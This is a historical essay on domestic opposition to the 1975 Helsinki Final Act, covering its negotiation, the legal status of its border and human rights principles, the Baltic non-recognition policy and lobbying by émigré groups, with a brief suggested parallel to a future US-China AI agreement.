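# Domestic opposition to the Helsinki Final Act in the United States and the West, and its lessons for AI agreements

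## What was signed at Helsinki, and why the United States took part

The Helsinki Final Act is a declaration on borders, security, trade and human rights in Europe. The leaders of thirty-five states, including US President Gerald Ford and Soviet General Secretary Leonid Brezhnev, signed it in Helsinki on 1 August 1975. Every European country except Albania and Andorra took part, according to the Ford Library, and so did Canada.

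Although the Final Act is not a treaty, it set off a bitter quarrel in the United States, where many people read it as Western acceptance of the Soviet conquests of the 1940s. The historian Sarah Snyder, in *Jerry, Don’t Go* (2010), counts the dispute among the causes of President Ford's defeat in the 1976 election, even though the document later helped popular movements against the communist governments of Eastern Europe. An American president who signed an agreement with China on the risks of artificial intelligence could well face a similar complaint that China gets something now and gives only promises in return.

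### A Soviet proposal and a long negotiation

Détente was the policy of reducing tension with the Soviet Union through negotiation, trade and arms control. President Richard Nixon pursued it from the early 1970s, and Ford inherited it. Henry Kissinger ran it for both presidents, first as national security adviser and then as Secretary of State.

The Soviet government first proposed a European security conference in 1954, long before détente. No general peace treaty had followed the Second World War in Europe, and the conference was meant to take the place of one. According to the retired American diplomat Yale Richmond, Moscow hoped to gain recognition of the postwar borders, cooperation among European states, arms reductions, and the withdrawal of American troops. The original plan excluded the United States and Canada.

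Western governments held back from the Soviet proposal for a conference through the 1950s and most of the 1960s. The Soviet Union revived the proposal after it invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, and at the end of that decade British intelligence analysts still regarded it as "an instrument of propaganda", according to a chronology from King's College London. But West European governments, including neutral ones, were tempted by the prospect of a calmer continent and more trade with the East. The NATO members would agree to a conference only if the United States and Canada took part and the agenda included human rights and the freer movement of people and information.

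Nixon and Brezhnev agreed to the conference at their Moscow summit in May 1972. Ambassadors began preparatory talks near Helsinki that November, and foreign ministers formally opened the conference on 3 July 1973. According to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the official documents, the two superpowers had expected it to end by September 1973. The main stage of bargaining, in Geneva, only began that month and lasted until 21 July 1975. Snyder cites a count of 4,700 proposals, drafts and papers and 2,500 formal sessions, most of them closed. In February 1975 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, complained to Kissinger, "Today, one country inserts one comma, tomorrow another country inserts another comma."

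### What the Final Act contained

The negotiators sorted their subjects into four groups, which they called baskets.

- **Basket One** dealt with security. It set out ten principles for relations between states, among them the inviolability of frontiers, non-intervention in internal affairs, and respect for human rights. It also asked governments to announce military manoeuvres in advance and to exchange observers at them.
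- **Basket Two** covered trade, industry, science, technology and the environment.
- **Basket Three** covered human contacts, information, culture and education. Its texts dealt with such things as reuniting divided families, marriages between citizens of different states, access to foreign newspapers and broadcasts, and the working conditions of journalists.
- **Basket Four** arranged for what would come afterwards: a meeting of experts in the first half of 1977, then a gathering of senior officials later that year to review the results.

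All of this was politically but not legally binding. International lawyers generally agree that an agreement creates legal obligations only if the parties intend it to, as the law article *Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* explains, and the Western delegations made clear at the conference that they had no such intention. A signatory that broke its word would therefore break no law, and other governments could respond only by reproaching it or withholding something it wanted. The Helsinki Commission (formally the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe), which Congress later set up to monitor the Final Act, called the Act "a nonbinding declaration of intentions" in a review two years after the signing.

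Because the Final Act was a political declaration, it needed no vote, whereas the US Constitution requires two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. Opponents in 1975 therefore had no ratification to defeat, which may be one reason so much of their anger focused on whether Ford should go to Helsinki.

### Why Washington joined a conference it had not wanted

In private, Kissinger was open about his low opinion of the conference. In May 1974 he told the Syrian foreign minister, "If it achieves security, it will be an accident", according to the Office of the Historian's *Basket III, May–December 1974*. On 15 August 1974, within a week of Ford's taking office, he told the new president, "We never wanted it but we went along with the Europeans", according to the White House memorandum reproduced in Wikisource's *Ford, Kissinger* (1974). He added that the Soviets wanted a substitute for a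 peace treaty and "more or less have that". The one large sticking point left was freedom of movement, which Kissinger thought meaningless, "a grandstand play to the left". When the British foreign secretary, James Callaghan, proposed in January 1975 that they get down to business and start with the conference, Kissinger asked whether the conference was business.

On 25 April 1975, after the *Washington Post* had attacked the coming summit, Kissinger complained to Ford that the European governments and the American press had pushed hard for a conference in the first place. "There is nothing in it for us," he said, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* for that month. He then advised that Ford must go if the summit took place.

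Kissinger liked to tailor his remarks to his listener, and some of this is banter. Still, he said much the same thing to a Syrian and a Briton. He advised attending because a refusal would have hurt relations with other governments, never because of the text itself.

The United States took part first of all for the sake of its allies. West European leaders were going to Helsinki in large numbers, and Snyder argues that an American refusal to join them would have split NATO. Kissinger's formal briefing for the trip, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Helsinki Summit, July 20–August 8, 1975*, puts "Alliance cohesion" at the head of the American objectives. According to the briefing, voters in the allied countries felt that relations with the East were changing and did not want Washington and Moscow to manage that change alone. Nixon had been holding summits with Brezhnev, so it was hard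 for the United States to object to Europeans meeting him too. Callaghan told Kissinger in person that he underestimated European interest in the project.

The conference also gave Western governments bargaining power, because Moscow wanted it badly and they did not. Kissinger's briefing lists three gains: the 1971 agreement on Berlin, in which the Soviet Union and the three Western occupying powers settled the status of the divided city; the treaty between East and West Germany; and the opening of talks on reducing the armies in central Europe. It describes all three as "to some degree related" to the West's gradual acceptance of a conference.

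That is a cautious phrase in a paper written to help a president defend his trip, but the dates give it some support. The Berlin agreement took effect in June 1972, and the preparatory talks for the conference opened only in November. In September, Kissinger travelled to Moscow to get the force-reduction talks in exchange for the conference. The force-reduction talks produced no reductions while Ford was in office, but by agreeing to them Moscow gave the White House an argument to use in Congress. Senator Mike Mansfield had regularly proposed since 1966 that the United States bring home a large part of its forces in Europe. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, told Ford over breakfast on 28 July 1975 that as long as a negotiation on mutual cuts was under way, it was easier to tell Congress that America could not cut alone.

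By 1975 the two sides had already traded most of this, and Brezhnev's personal stake was the main thing left to bargain with. The Office of the Historian's *Concluding CSCE, January 1975–July 1975* records that in February Gromyko pressed Kissinger for a closing summit in April, or May at the latest, and said that the impatience was Brezhnev's own. Two weeks earlier, Kissinger had told Callaghan that he was in no hurry, because a summit as late as September would serve as "a guarantee of their good behavior, at least until then". In the same conversation he admitted that the West had in effect conceded the summit and had little left to withhold: "We have given it all away already."

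Shortly before Ford met Brezhnev at Helsinki, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* described the Soviet leader to him as vain, in uncertain health, and facing a Party Congress in February 1976 that would almost certainly be his last, though it turned out not to be. The conference was an achievement "denied all his more illustrious predecessors", and détente was the record he would have to defend. Kissinger concluded that this gave Ford a strong position in the negotiation he did care about, on limiting strategic nuclear weapons. Staying away from Helsinki would have humiliated Brezhnev just when Washington wanted something from him. Ford had also given his word in January, when he wrote to Brezhnev that the conference "must in my view be brought to a successful conclusion".

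The sources conflict on how hard the United States pushed for human rights. The July briefing lists human rights as one way the West exploited Moscow's eagerness, and credits "energetic efforts" by the United States, its allies and the neutral states for getting Basket Three onto the agenda. Five months earlier, Kissinger had assured Gromyko that the United States had backed the Soviet view on several Basket Three issues and opposed it on none. Kissinger had an obvious motive to flatter Gromyko, and American diplomats in Geneva may have been doing more than he admitted. But Richmond also describes a delegation instructed to support the allies without confronting the Soviets, and says that Washington left "the heavy lifting" to others. Gromyko complained that the Americans behaved like observers. Snyder suggests that this aloofness did harm later, when the administration had to present the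 Final Act as important and good for the United States.

Ford seems to have had a higher opinion of the document than Kissinger did. In his memoirs he called it a political victory for the West, citing especially the language allowing borders to change by peaceful means. The memoirs appeared in 1979, after the fight over the document had done him considerable harm, so they are weak evidence of what he believed in the spring of 1975.

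### The mood of mid-1975

The summit came at a bad time for any president, and especially for Ford, who had never won a national election. He was the Republican leader in the House of Representatives until Nixon chose him as vice president in late 1973, and he became president when Watergate forced Nixon out in August 1974. On Ford's first day in office, Kissinger wrote to Gromyko to promise continuity and warn him that the change of president would not end the past year's criticism of American policy towards Moscow.

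The situation worsened in April 1975, when Saigon fell to the North Vietnamese army and a war that had killed more than 58,000 Americans ended in a communist victory. Talks on a follow-up to the 1972 strategic arms agreement had stalled. Kissinger's July memorandum lists other problems that Brezhnev would have noticed: the failure of a trade deal the previous December, an outcry over Soviet grain purchases, publicity about a Soviet base in Somalia, and allegations that Moscow was cheating on the existing arms agreement. Kissinger thought Brezhnev must be wondering whether Ford would abandon détente or lose office to someone more militant. In Snyder's reading, the conference became a focal point for people who already believed the United States had conceded too much. If so, much of the anger in July 1975 had little to do with the contents of the Final Act.

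Americans with family roots in Eastern Europe had a more specific grievance. In February 1945 Franklin Roosevelt, Winston Churchill and Joseph Stalin had met at Yalta, in Crimea, to settle the shape of postwar Europe. Stalin promised free elections but kept the Red Army in Eastern Europe. Many Polish, Baltic and Ukrainian Americans, among others, remembered Yalta as the place where an American president signed their homelands away. Helsinki looked to them like a repeat, with a Soviet leader again signing promises of freedom at a summit. On 23 July 1975 representatives of ten ethnic organisations sent Ford a joint message, which Snyder cites as an example of leaders comparing his trip to Yalta. The White House could present the human rights passages as a Western gain, but they were unlikely to reassure people who had seen such promises before.

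Officials expected opposition at home. On the day Kissinger told Ford that there was nothing in the conference for the United States, his counsellor Helmut Sonnenfeldt reported on a meeting with officers of the American Jewish Committee, who thought Washington had bargained too weakly on human rights. Sonnenfeldt had answered them partly by saying that the administration had its own doubts about whether the conference was wise. He predicted that the conference would be the next issue on which "an ethnic coalition plus others will belabor the Administration".

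The main events of the following months came in this order:

- **9 April 1975:** Ford asks Kissinger whether the Final Act will "raise hell with our Baltic friends", and says they must find a way to reassure them.
- **25 April:** The *Washington Post* attacks the planned summit, and Sonnenfeldt gives his warning.
- **30 April:** Saigon falls.
- **30 June:** The exiled Russian writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn speaks in Washington at a dinner given by the AFL–CIO, the American trade union federation. Ford does not attend, and in the following days declines to receive him.
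- **21 July:** Negotiators in Geneva finish the text.
- **23 July:** The *Wall Street Journal* prints an editorial under the headline "Jerry, Don't Go".
- **25 July:** Ford meets sixteen ethnic leaders and seven members of Congress at the White House.
- **26 July:** Ford leaves for Europe, stopping in West Germany and Poland on the way to Helsinki.
- **1 August:** Ford addresses the conference, and the thirty-five leaders sign the Final Act.
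- **4 August:** Ford returns to Washington after visits to Romania and Yugoslavia.
- **June 1976:** With Ford in the middle of a fight for the Republican nomination, Congress creates the Helsinki Commission.

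## Did the Final Act accept Soviet conquests?

Many opponents of the Final Act feared that it would "put a seal of approval on the political division of Europe", as Ford summarised their view in a statement he read at the White House on 25 July 1975 (Ford, 1975, *Text of Remarks at a Meeting With Representatives of Americans of Eastern European Background*). Fifty years later CEPA (2025), a think tank that works on European security, described the bargain more crudely, saying that the West recognised the Soviet empire's frontiers and received "unenforceable promises on human rights".

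The charge combines three claims. The first, that the United States legally recognised the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, is wrong. The second, that the signatories made Europe's postwar borders legally permanent, is mostly wrong. The third, that a summit of thirty-five leaders gave Soviet control of Eastern Europe a political standing it had lacked before, is much harder to dismiss, and Kissinger privately believed a good part of it.

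### What the signatories promised

The critics' best evidence is Principle III of the CSCE's *Final Act* (1975), on the inviolability of frontiers. In it, the participating states "regard as inviolable all one another's frontiers" and promise to refrain "now and in the future from assaulting these frontiers". They also promise not to demand or carry out the "seizure and usurpation" of one another's territory.

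Under Principle III of the Final Act, frontiers were "inviolable", meaning that no state could attack across them or seize the land behind them. Neighbours could still agree to move a frontier, although "inviolable" sounds a lot like "permanent" in ordinary English. The clause on peaceful change in Principle I lets states alter their frontiers "by peaceful means and by agreement", as long as they follow international law. The signatories also agreed to interpret each principle in the light of the others, so no government could properly cite Principle III and leave out peaceful change.

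In Principle IV, on territorial integrity, the signatories promise not to occupy or acquire one another's territory by force or the threat of force. The principle ends: "No such occupation or acquisition will be recognized as legal."

Other principles conflicted with Soviet conduct. Principles II and VI rule out the use of force and armed intervention against another participating state. After invading Czechoslovakia, Moscow had claimed a right to intervene in any socialist state where socialism was under threat, a claim that became known as the Brezhnev Doctrine. Keith Hamilton, a historian at the British Foreign Office, argues in Kandiah and Staerck (2006), *The Helsinki Negotiations*, that the principles implicitly rejected this doctrine because they applied to every participant, whatever its political system.

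Principle VII commits governments to respect "freedom of thought, conscience, religion or belief" and confirms the individual's right to know and act upon his rights. Under Principle VIII, all peoples may determine their political status "in full freedom" and "when and as they wish". A Soviet government that honoured Principle VIII could hardly have kept control of Eastern Europe.

Principle VI forbids intervention in matters within another state's domestic jurisdiction. The historian Péter Bencsik points out in *CSCE, Helsinki* (Betekintő, 2025) that communist governments could cite this principle whenever a Western government complained about human rights.

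American negotiators had worked to make sure that none of these promises had legal force. On 21 July 1975 Denis Clift, of the National Security Council staff, drafted a memorandum for Ford explaining how, which the Office of the Historian prints among its documents on the summit. Clift listed three disclaimers:

- **No registration.** Article 102 of the United Nations Charter requires members to register every treaty and international agreement. The Final Act includes a statement that it is not eligible for registration, which implies that it is neither.
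- **A letter to the United Nations.** The Finnish government would send the text to the Secretary-General with a letter, in wording that all the participants adopted, stating that neither the Final Act nor the documents it refers to are treaties or international agreements.
- **The closing passage.** The leaders sign because of the "high political significance" they attach to the results, and declare that they are determined to act on them. Clift called this an indirect disclaimer, because it describes a political commitment where a treaty would have a legal one.

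According to Harold Russell (1976), in *The Helsinki Declaration*, the American delegation worried that the text on military manoeuvres was ambiguous about whether it was legally binding, because it listed measures that states "will" take. The delegation put on record that it did not regard that text as legally binding either, and nobody objected.

Some legal scholars disagree. Sadigbayli (2022), in *Codification of the inviolability of frontiers principle in the Helsinki Final Act*, reports the view that the ten principles bind states anyway, because they restate customary international law and the UN Charter. This view supports the critics less than it might seem to, because every UN member already had a duty not to attack a neighbour's frontier, and that duty has no bearing on whether the neighbour acquired its land legitimately.

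The disclaimers also covered the human rights clauses, which was awkward for the White House. They comforted Lithuanian Americans worried about borders but were bad news for anyone counting on Basket Three. Ford acknowledged in his statement that a different group of critics thought the whole exercise meaningless because nobody could enforce it.

### The Baltic states

The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in August 1940, after threatening them with force. On 23 July, while the takeover was still under way, the acting US Secretary of State, Sumner Welles, had denounced the "devious processes" by which a powerful neighbour was destroying the independence of three small republics. Grassley (2020) read his statement into the Senate record in *Welles Declaration Anniversary*. The statement began the US policy of not recognising the annexation, and the United States kept to that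 policy until the three countries regained their independence in 1991.

Other Western governments were less strict than the United States. Tikhonravov (2022) compares their policies in *Recognition De Facto, Recognition De Jure, and the United States' Policy*. In 1947 British ministers told Parliament that they recognised the Soviet absorption of the Baltic states de facto (as a fact) but not de jure (in law). Canada took the same position. Australia did too until 1974, when it also recognised the annexation in law, but a new government withdrew that legal recognition the next year. American officials used neither term and refused to accept the annexation.

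The Australian episode shows that a government grants recognition by deciding to do so and announcing the decision. Ford announced the opposite on 25 July, when he told his visitors that the United States "has never recognized the Soviet incorporation" of the three Baltic countries and "is not doing so now".

Critics argued in 1975 that Ford's signature would implicitly recognize the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states, because he was promising to treat all European frontiers as inviolable and one of those frontiers enclosed the Baltic states. Julius Silverman, a British member of Parliament, had made a similar argument in 1947. He maintained that the Americans had accepted the annexation without saying so when they agreed, at the Potsdam conference of 1945, to the eventual transfer of the city of Königsberg to the Soviet Union, since the only Soviet territory next to Königsberg was Lithuania.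 Robert Barry, a State Department official, gave Congress the standard American reply in 1979. Recognition, he said, "is ours to extend or withhold, and we have not extended it", and other people could not infer it from particular American acts.

The drafting history also counts against the charge. Russell prints the Soviet Union's proposal from the opening of the conference in 1973, which would have had the participants respect the territorial integrity of all European states "within their present frontiers". That phrase would have been very hard to reconcile with non-recognition, because the Soviet Union's frontiers in 1973 included the Baltic coast. Principle IV omits the phrase. The signatories promised to respect the Soviet Union's territorial integrity without agreeing on what its territory lawfully was. They also noted that the declaration "does not affect their rights and obligations",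 which left the American position unchanged.

Ford also relied on the closing sentence of Principle IV, which says that no "such" occupation will be recognised as legal. That sentence probably supports him less than he suggested. "Such" refers to occupations that the signatories promise to refrain from, and a government can only refrain from something it has not yet done, so a Soviet lawyer could have argued that the sentence did not cover the occupations of 1940. It is more useful against later conquests. Bloed (2025), in *The USA could be violating the Helsinki Final Act*, invoked the Final Act against an apparent Trump administration plan to consider recognising Russia's annexation of Crimea.

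Snyder is therefore right that the many critics who thought the Final Act formally recognised the annexation were mistaken. Their mistake was partly excusable, because the text runs to sixty printed pages and, according to Russell, was not available to the public until a week before the signing.

### Europe's borders

Germany had lost far more land than any other country whose borders were still in dispute. In 1945 the victorious powers gave Poland about 101,000 square kilometres of German territory east of the rivers Oder and Neisse, subject to a final settlement at a peace conference that never met. For two decades West German governments refused to accept either the Polish border or the existence of East Germany. Willy Brandt, who became chancellor in 1969, changed this policy and negotiated four treaties with the communist states.

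| Treaty with | Signed | What West Germany accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 12 August 1970 | All European frontiers are inviolable as they stand, including the Oder–Neisse line and the border with East Germany; West Germany has no territorial claims and will make none |
| Poland | 7 December 1970 | The Oder–Neisse line is Poland's western frontier |
| East Germany | 21 December 1972 | The border between the two German states is inviolable; neither can represent the other |
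| Czechoslovakia | 11 December 1973 | The common border is inviolable; the Munich Agreement of 1938 is invalid |

These treaties were legally binding, and their wording was tougher than anything in the Final Act. In the Moscow treaty, reproduced in The Atlantic Community Quarterly's *Documents in the Russo-German Accord*, West Germany promised to respect the territorial integrity of all European states "within their present frontiers", a phrase the Soviet Union later failed to get into the Final Act. Bencsik concludes that the treaties made the original Soviet purpose for the conference almost obsolete.

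Even these treaties did not make the borders permanent. On the day of the Moscow signing, the West German government sent a letter stating that the treaty did not conflict with its aim of a peace in which Germans would recover their unity "in free self-determination". It also told the United States, Britain and France that the wartime victors kept their rights over Germany as a whole, since there was still no peace settlement. Brandt defended the treaty in his *Televised address from Moscow on the German-Soviet treaty, 12 August 1970* (Willy Brandt Biography), saying of the land east of the Oder and Neisse that "nothing is lost which had not already been forfeited a long time ago". Ford made much the same case for the Final Act five years later.

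The communist governments still wanted a text that all of Europe had signed. According to Bencsik, East Germany at first tried to have the conference declare borders immutable, meaning that nobody could change them by any method. Western governments refused. Sadigbayli explains that they had agreed to take part on the understanding that the final document would not imply that borders were immutable. Germany was the main reason, but they also hoped to build a European union one day and did not want a text that might hinder it.

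East Germany then fell back on inviolability, and the argument moved to peaceful change, where it lasted almost a year, from April 1974 to March 1975. West Germany withheld its final consent to Principle III until the others had settled the wording and placement of the clause on peaceful change. Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the foreign minister, made clear that no German government would sign without a satisfactory answer. Kissinger found the demand a nuisance but did much to resolve it. Under the compromise, peaceful change got a single sentence in Principle I, well away from the word "inviolable" in Principle III.

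Ford called that sentence "a major concession" by the communist side, and as a matter of law he was right. The Soviet draft of 1973 would also have barred the participants from making territorial claims on each other. Under the final text, a government may not demand the seizure of its neighbour's land, but it can keep asking for a new border or for national unity indefinitely.

The clause had little practical value in 1975, because any change by agreement needed the consent of governments that answered to Moscow. Ford warned against hoping for "any immediate change in the map of Europe". Bencsik argues that Helsinki made German reunification possible in 1990. That may be too strong, because the letter of August 1970 had already kept the question of reunification open. But a declaration of immutable borders signed by thirty-five states would probably have been a serious obstacle.

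### Political standing

The more careful critics based their case on how the ceremony would look, not on law, so no disclaimer in the text could answer them. In April 1975 the *Washington Post* complained that the Conference was asking the West to "sanctify" the existing order in Europe. That June the *New York Times* wrote in an editorial that the summit would "seem to consecrate the status quo".

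Kissinger thought they had a point. On 9 April he told Ford that he had signed a memorandum on the Baltic states, and conceded that the conference technically added little to their legal status. But he added, "Practically that is not true—that is why the Soviet Union wants it," and said the text had "numerous references to the sanctity of frontiers". The exchange, printed by the Office of the Historian, is good evidence of what he believed, because he was talking in private to a president who would have to defend the document, and the admission helped neither of them. It also helps to explain why Moscow cared so much about a text with no legal force.

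His briefing paper for the summit makes the same judgment at greater length. Western governments had made "absolutely clear" that agreeing to Principle III did not mean formally recognising existing frontiers, but the Soviets would still come away with "some basis to claim" that Europe had confirmed its borders and accepted the political results of the war. Much would depend on which side was better at spreading its own account of the conference, and he thought Moscow would start with the advantage. The Soviet Union would benefit from the solemn occasion and from the simple message that peace had arrived. The West had to explain that the achievements were modest, that the proof was still to come, and that it still needed strong defences.

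The British ambassador in Moscow, Sir Terence Garvey, reached a similar view five weeks after the signing, in a dispatch of 9 September 1975 that Hamilton quotes. By European security, Garvey wrote, Moscow meant making permanent the order that it had built since 1944 through "arms, diplomacy and skulduggery". He did not expect the disclaimers or the clause on peaceful change to make much difference. He thought Soviet leaders would read the Western signatures as confirmation that NATO would not try to reverse the changes to the map of Europe, and that they wanted Eastern Europeans to take note "in case anyone there had been hoping for change". In his view, they had also gained a propaganda success at home and quotations to use against Western opponents of détente.

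Even Garvey, one of the more sceptical British observers, granted that the Final Act was very different from the early Soviet proposals and held gains for the West. His dispatch is also better evidence of what Moscow wanted than of what it got. It does not show that Poles or Estonians thought any better of Soviet rule because Ford had signed the Act.

This claim is also hard to judge because standing depends partly on what people say about it. Genscher told the West German parliament on 25 July that the conference had not made the status quo final, and warned that "what the Conference did not do by texts we should not do by words". Russell, who favoured the conference, thought the North American press had done this, and had given Moscow most of what it failed to win in the negotiations. He has a point, since a Lithuanian who heard American newspapers announce that Ford had signed away the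 Baltic states would have had good reason to believe it. But press coverage cannot be the whole explanation, because Moscow had been asking for the conference since 1954, long before American newspapers took an interest in it.

### Did the West give anything up?

Ford tried to meet the charge in his statement of 25 July by comparing what the West had given up with what it had obtained. He said the open countries "already practice what the Helsinki accords preach" and had no intention of doing what the Final Act prohibits, such as using force or restricting freedoms. They were promising nothing beyond their own moral and legal standards and existing commitments such as the UN Charter. The closed countries, however, were publicly promising freer movement of people, information and ideas, which would give the world a yardstick for judging them. Even partial success would improve life in Eastern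 Europe, he argued, and if it all failed, Europe would be "no worse off than it is now."

As an account of obligations this is hard to fault. The United States gave up no territory, no legal right and no existing policy.

But Ford counted only promises, and Brezhnev wanted the summit most. In the same statement, Ford pointed out that the Warsaw Pact had met important Western preconditions, the Berlin agreement and the talks on reducing forces, before the United States agreed to go to Helsinki. If the Soviet Union made concessions to get the summit, the summit was itself a Western concession. Ford would have had a stronger argument if he had said that the West was agreeing to a ceremony in exchange for reasonable concessions, most of which it had already received. That argument would have been hard to make in a speech, because the Berlin agreement was four years old and the force talks had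 not removed any soldiers.

The "no worse off" claim is also doubtful, and some of Ford's own officials seem to have thought so. According to Russell, the State Department played down the conference because it feared that euphoria over Helsinki would increase the pressure to withdraw American troops from Europe. If the troops had left and the Soviet promises had come to nothing, the West would have been worse off than before.

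The best reply to Ford, though, concerns timing, and the *New York Times* made it in the same June editorial, which Snyder quotes. Moscow would get the summit it wanted immediately, but the West would not know for years how far, if at all, the Soviet Union would carry out "its own vague promises". The West could not take back the summit once it had been held, while the freedoms in Basket Three depended on years of work by officials who had strong reasons to delay. Once Ford had signed, the United States could no longer threaten to stay away.

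The wording of Basket Three made delay easy. In Principle III the signatories "regard" frontiers as inviolable from the day they sign, but in the passages on travel that Bencsik quotes, they "intend to facilitate" wider travel and "gradually to simplify" the procedures for leaving and entering a country. A government could keep its exit visas for a decade and still claim to be simplifying its procedures. Some Soviet leaders apparently planned to delay in this way. The Politburo was nervous about the human contacts provisions, and Bencsik writes that Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, helped to win it over because he thought the concessions should exist only on paper.

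The early results supported the critics. NATO's first report on the subject, *Implementation of the Final Act of the CSCE*, found only a few examples of action by Warsaw Pact governments in the short time since the summit.

The later record is more favourable to Ford, though historians disagree about how much. The political scientist Daniel Thomas argues that the human rights promises encouraged dissident groups, which then undermined communist rule by demanding that governments keep those promises. Bencsik contrasts this with the work of Robert Brier, who argues that Helsinki did not create the dissident movements and that those movements played almost no part in the fall of communism.

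Either way, the participating states did not declare until October 1991, sixteen years after the signing, that human rights commitments were a legitimate concern of all of them and not purely an internal affair (Centre for European Reform, 2025). The Soviet Union ceased to exist within three months of that declaration.

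## The campaign by Baltic and East European émigré organisations

Baltic Americans began lobbying over the conference in 1972, when the preparatory talks were starting. By the summer of 1975, Polish, Ukrainian, Hungarian, Czech and Slovak groups had joined them. The groups got Ford to promise publicly that the Final Act would not change American policy on the Baltic states, but they did not get the text changed, and Ford still went to Helsinki.

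### The organisations and what they feared

The Joint Baltic American National Committee did most of the early campaigning. The American Latvian Association, the Estonian American National Council and the Lithuanian American Council set it up in April 1961 to lobby for them in Washington. According to *Traveling the Road of Baltic Independence* (Einertson 2024), the committee at first consisted mainly of the three organisations' chairmen, who met at least once a year. In the early 1970s it hired a public relations director. Its members went to Helsinki and Geneva to follow the conference and visited officials in Washington, including Ford while he was vice president.

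Much of what historians know about this work comes from a 1978 article by John Genys in the *Journal of Baltic Studies*, which both Einertson and Snyder draw on. Genys had signed the committee's letters to Congress in May and June 1975 for the Lithuanian American Council, so he had some stake in how effective the campaign looked.

Aloysius Mazewski led both the Polish American Congress and the Polish National Alliance. Lev Dobriansky led the main Ukrainian body, the Ukrainian Congress Committee of America. Other organisations included the Hungarian Freedom Fighters Association, the Czechoslovak National Council of America, the Slovak League of America and, in New York, the Assembly of Captive European Nations. "Captive nations" was the American anti-communist name for the peoples under Soviet or communist rule. The Supreme Committee for the Liberation of Lithuania, an exile body, made the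 conference one of its most pressing international concerns (Banionis, 2022).

The Baltic groups stood to lose the US policy of not recognising the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Polish or Hungarian Americans could object to the symbolism of the summit, but they had no comparable legal position to protect because the United States had ordinary diplomatic relations with the communist governments in Warsaw, Prague and Budapest. Kissinger, in *Impact of European Security Conference on Baltic States*, reminded Ford that the United States still accredited diplomats commissioned by the last independent Baltic governments, with Latvian and Lithuanian missions in Washington and an Estonian one in New York.

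Joseph Gaila, president of the Lithuanian-American Community, argued that the policy also did some good inside the Soviet Union. In a letter of 28 April 1975, he wrote that the uncertain status of the Baltic countries discouraged Soviet citizens from settling there and made the authorities more cautious about repression. He offered no evidence, though any would have been hard to find. The letter is one of many in the appendix to the House Committee on International Relations' *Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe* (1975), the record of a hearing held that May.

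Many of the letter writers feared a slow erosion of the policy more than a formal reversal. The Joint Baltic committee conceded on 13 May that the declaration would not have the force of a treaty or change the legal status of the Baltic states. It objected that, by signing, the United States would accept the annexation "without officially stating so". It said this had already begun, citing visits by the American consul in Leningrad, Joseph Neubert, to officials in the Baltic capitals. Neubert told the *New York Times* that the policy had not changed, but acknowledged that he was in effect the American ambassador to the three republics.

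Kissinger had assured Ford that the Baltic community "generally has not objected" to practical dealings with Soviet authorities in the Baltic states. That may have been true of postal matters and cultural exchanges, but the committee clearly objected to the consul's visits. Kissinger and the committee were closer on Soviet intentions. He wrote that Moscow was not pressing Washington to drop non-recognition and might be hoping that time and détente would gradually weaken the policy.

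### The meeting of 27 February and the mail campaign

Ford met nine Baltic American representatives and Representative Edward Derwinski, an Illinois Republican, at the White House on 27 February 1975. He told them that the United States still did not recognise Soviet control of the Baltic states. The most detailed account comes from Bill Anderson, a *Chicago Tribune* columnist, whose articles the House committee reprinted.

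According to Anderson, Derwinski submitted the nine names shortly before an hour the White House had set aside for members of Congress. Kissinger's National Security Council staff objected that the guests would attract publicity and damage dealings with Moscow. Ford's own staff prevailed, but on condition that the visitors talk only about domestic matters and keep quiet about the meeting. The plan failed when a *Tribune* reporter noticed Derwinski's car parked beside the council's offices.

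The guests included an old friend of Ford's, a doctor from the president's home town of Grand Rapids. Another guest, Kazys Bobelis, was a physician and president of the Lithuanian American Council. He told a correspondent for Voice of America, the government's foreign broadcaster, that he was pleased with Ford's concern. Anderson reported that a call from the National Security Council stopped the broadcast, and that someone marked the photographs "Not to be used in publications". Radio Liberty, a station partly funded by the American government, broadcast the interview in Lithuanian anyway.

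Anderson relied on unnamed sources and openly took the visitors' side, writing that they had got only "ice water" from Kissinger. His most serious allegation was that Kissinger meant to use the conference to abandon non-recognition. In his memorandum to Ford, however, Kissinger treated non-recognition as settled policy and explained why the conference would not affect it. Still, the attempt to hide a friendly meeting made the allegation easy to believe. The Joint Baltic committee and a Baltic group in Detroit both cited the suppressed broadcast in letters to Congress.

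After the first columns appeared in March, the White House, the State Department and Congress received many letters, telegrams and telephone calls. Bobelis estimated that the White House had received more than 6,000 letters and telegrams, while White House staff acknowledged about 1,000. Derwinski, who was receiving hundreds of messages a day, said the issue had drawn a greater response than most foreign policy questions he had dealt with in more than a decade in the House.

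In the summer, most letters to the White House about the Final Act still opposed it. Snyder cites a sample with 558 letters against and 32 in favour. The ten ethnic organisations that sent a joint message on 23 July included Polish, Ukrainian, Slovak, Hungarian, Albanian and Croatian groups as well as Baltic and Belarusian ones. At least three of the ten were Michigan groups, so Ford was hearing from voters in his home state.

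Opponents of Soviet rule also wrote from inside the occupied countries. The *Estonian and Latvian Memorandum to the Conference on Security and Cooperation* (1975), signed in Tallinn and Riga on 17 June, was addressed to every government taking part. The émigré journal *Lituanus* printed it that autumn, after their leaders had signed the Final Act.

### Derwinski and the non-recognition resolutions

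Derwinski was well placed to act as a go-between because he was the second-ranking Republican on the House Committee on International Relations and chaired the party's division for ethnic voters. He publicly pressed the State Department for a stronger commitment and privately told the White House what would satisfy the Baltic groups.

He was also the most active House sponsor of a set of similar resolutions on the Baltic states. They called on the American delegation not to agree to any recognition by the conference of the states' annexation. These were concurrent resolutions, which express the opinion of both houses of Congress but do not have the force of law. By May, the Joint Baltic committee counted 89 representatives and ten senators as sponsors, ranging from conservatives such as Barry Goldwater and Philip Crane to liberals such as Gaylord Nelson and Donald Fraser.

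On 11 April Robert McCloskey, who handled the State Department's relations with Congress, wrote that the department agreed with the resolutions on this point and that non-recognition remained American policy. The argument then shifted to whether American diplomats would state that policy at the conference, in front of the Soviet delegation.

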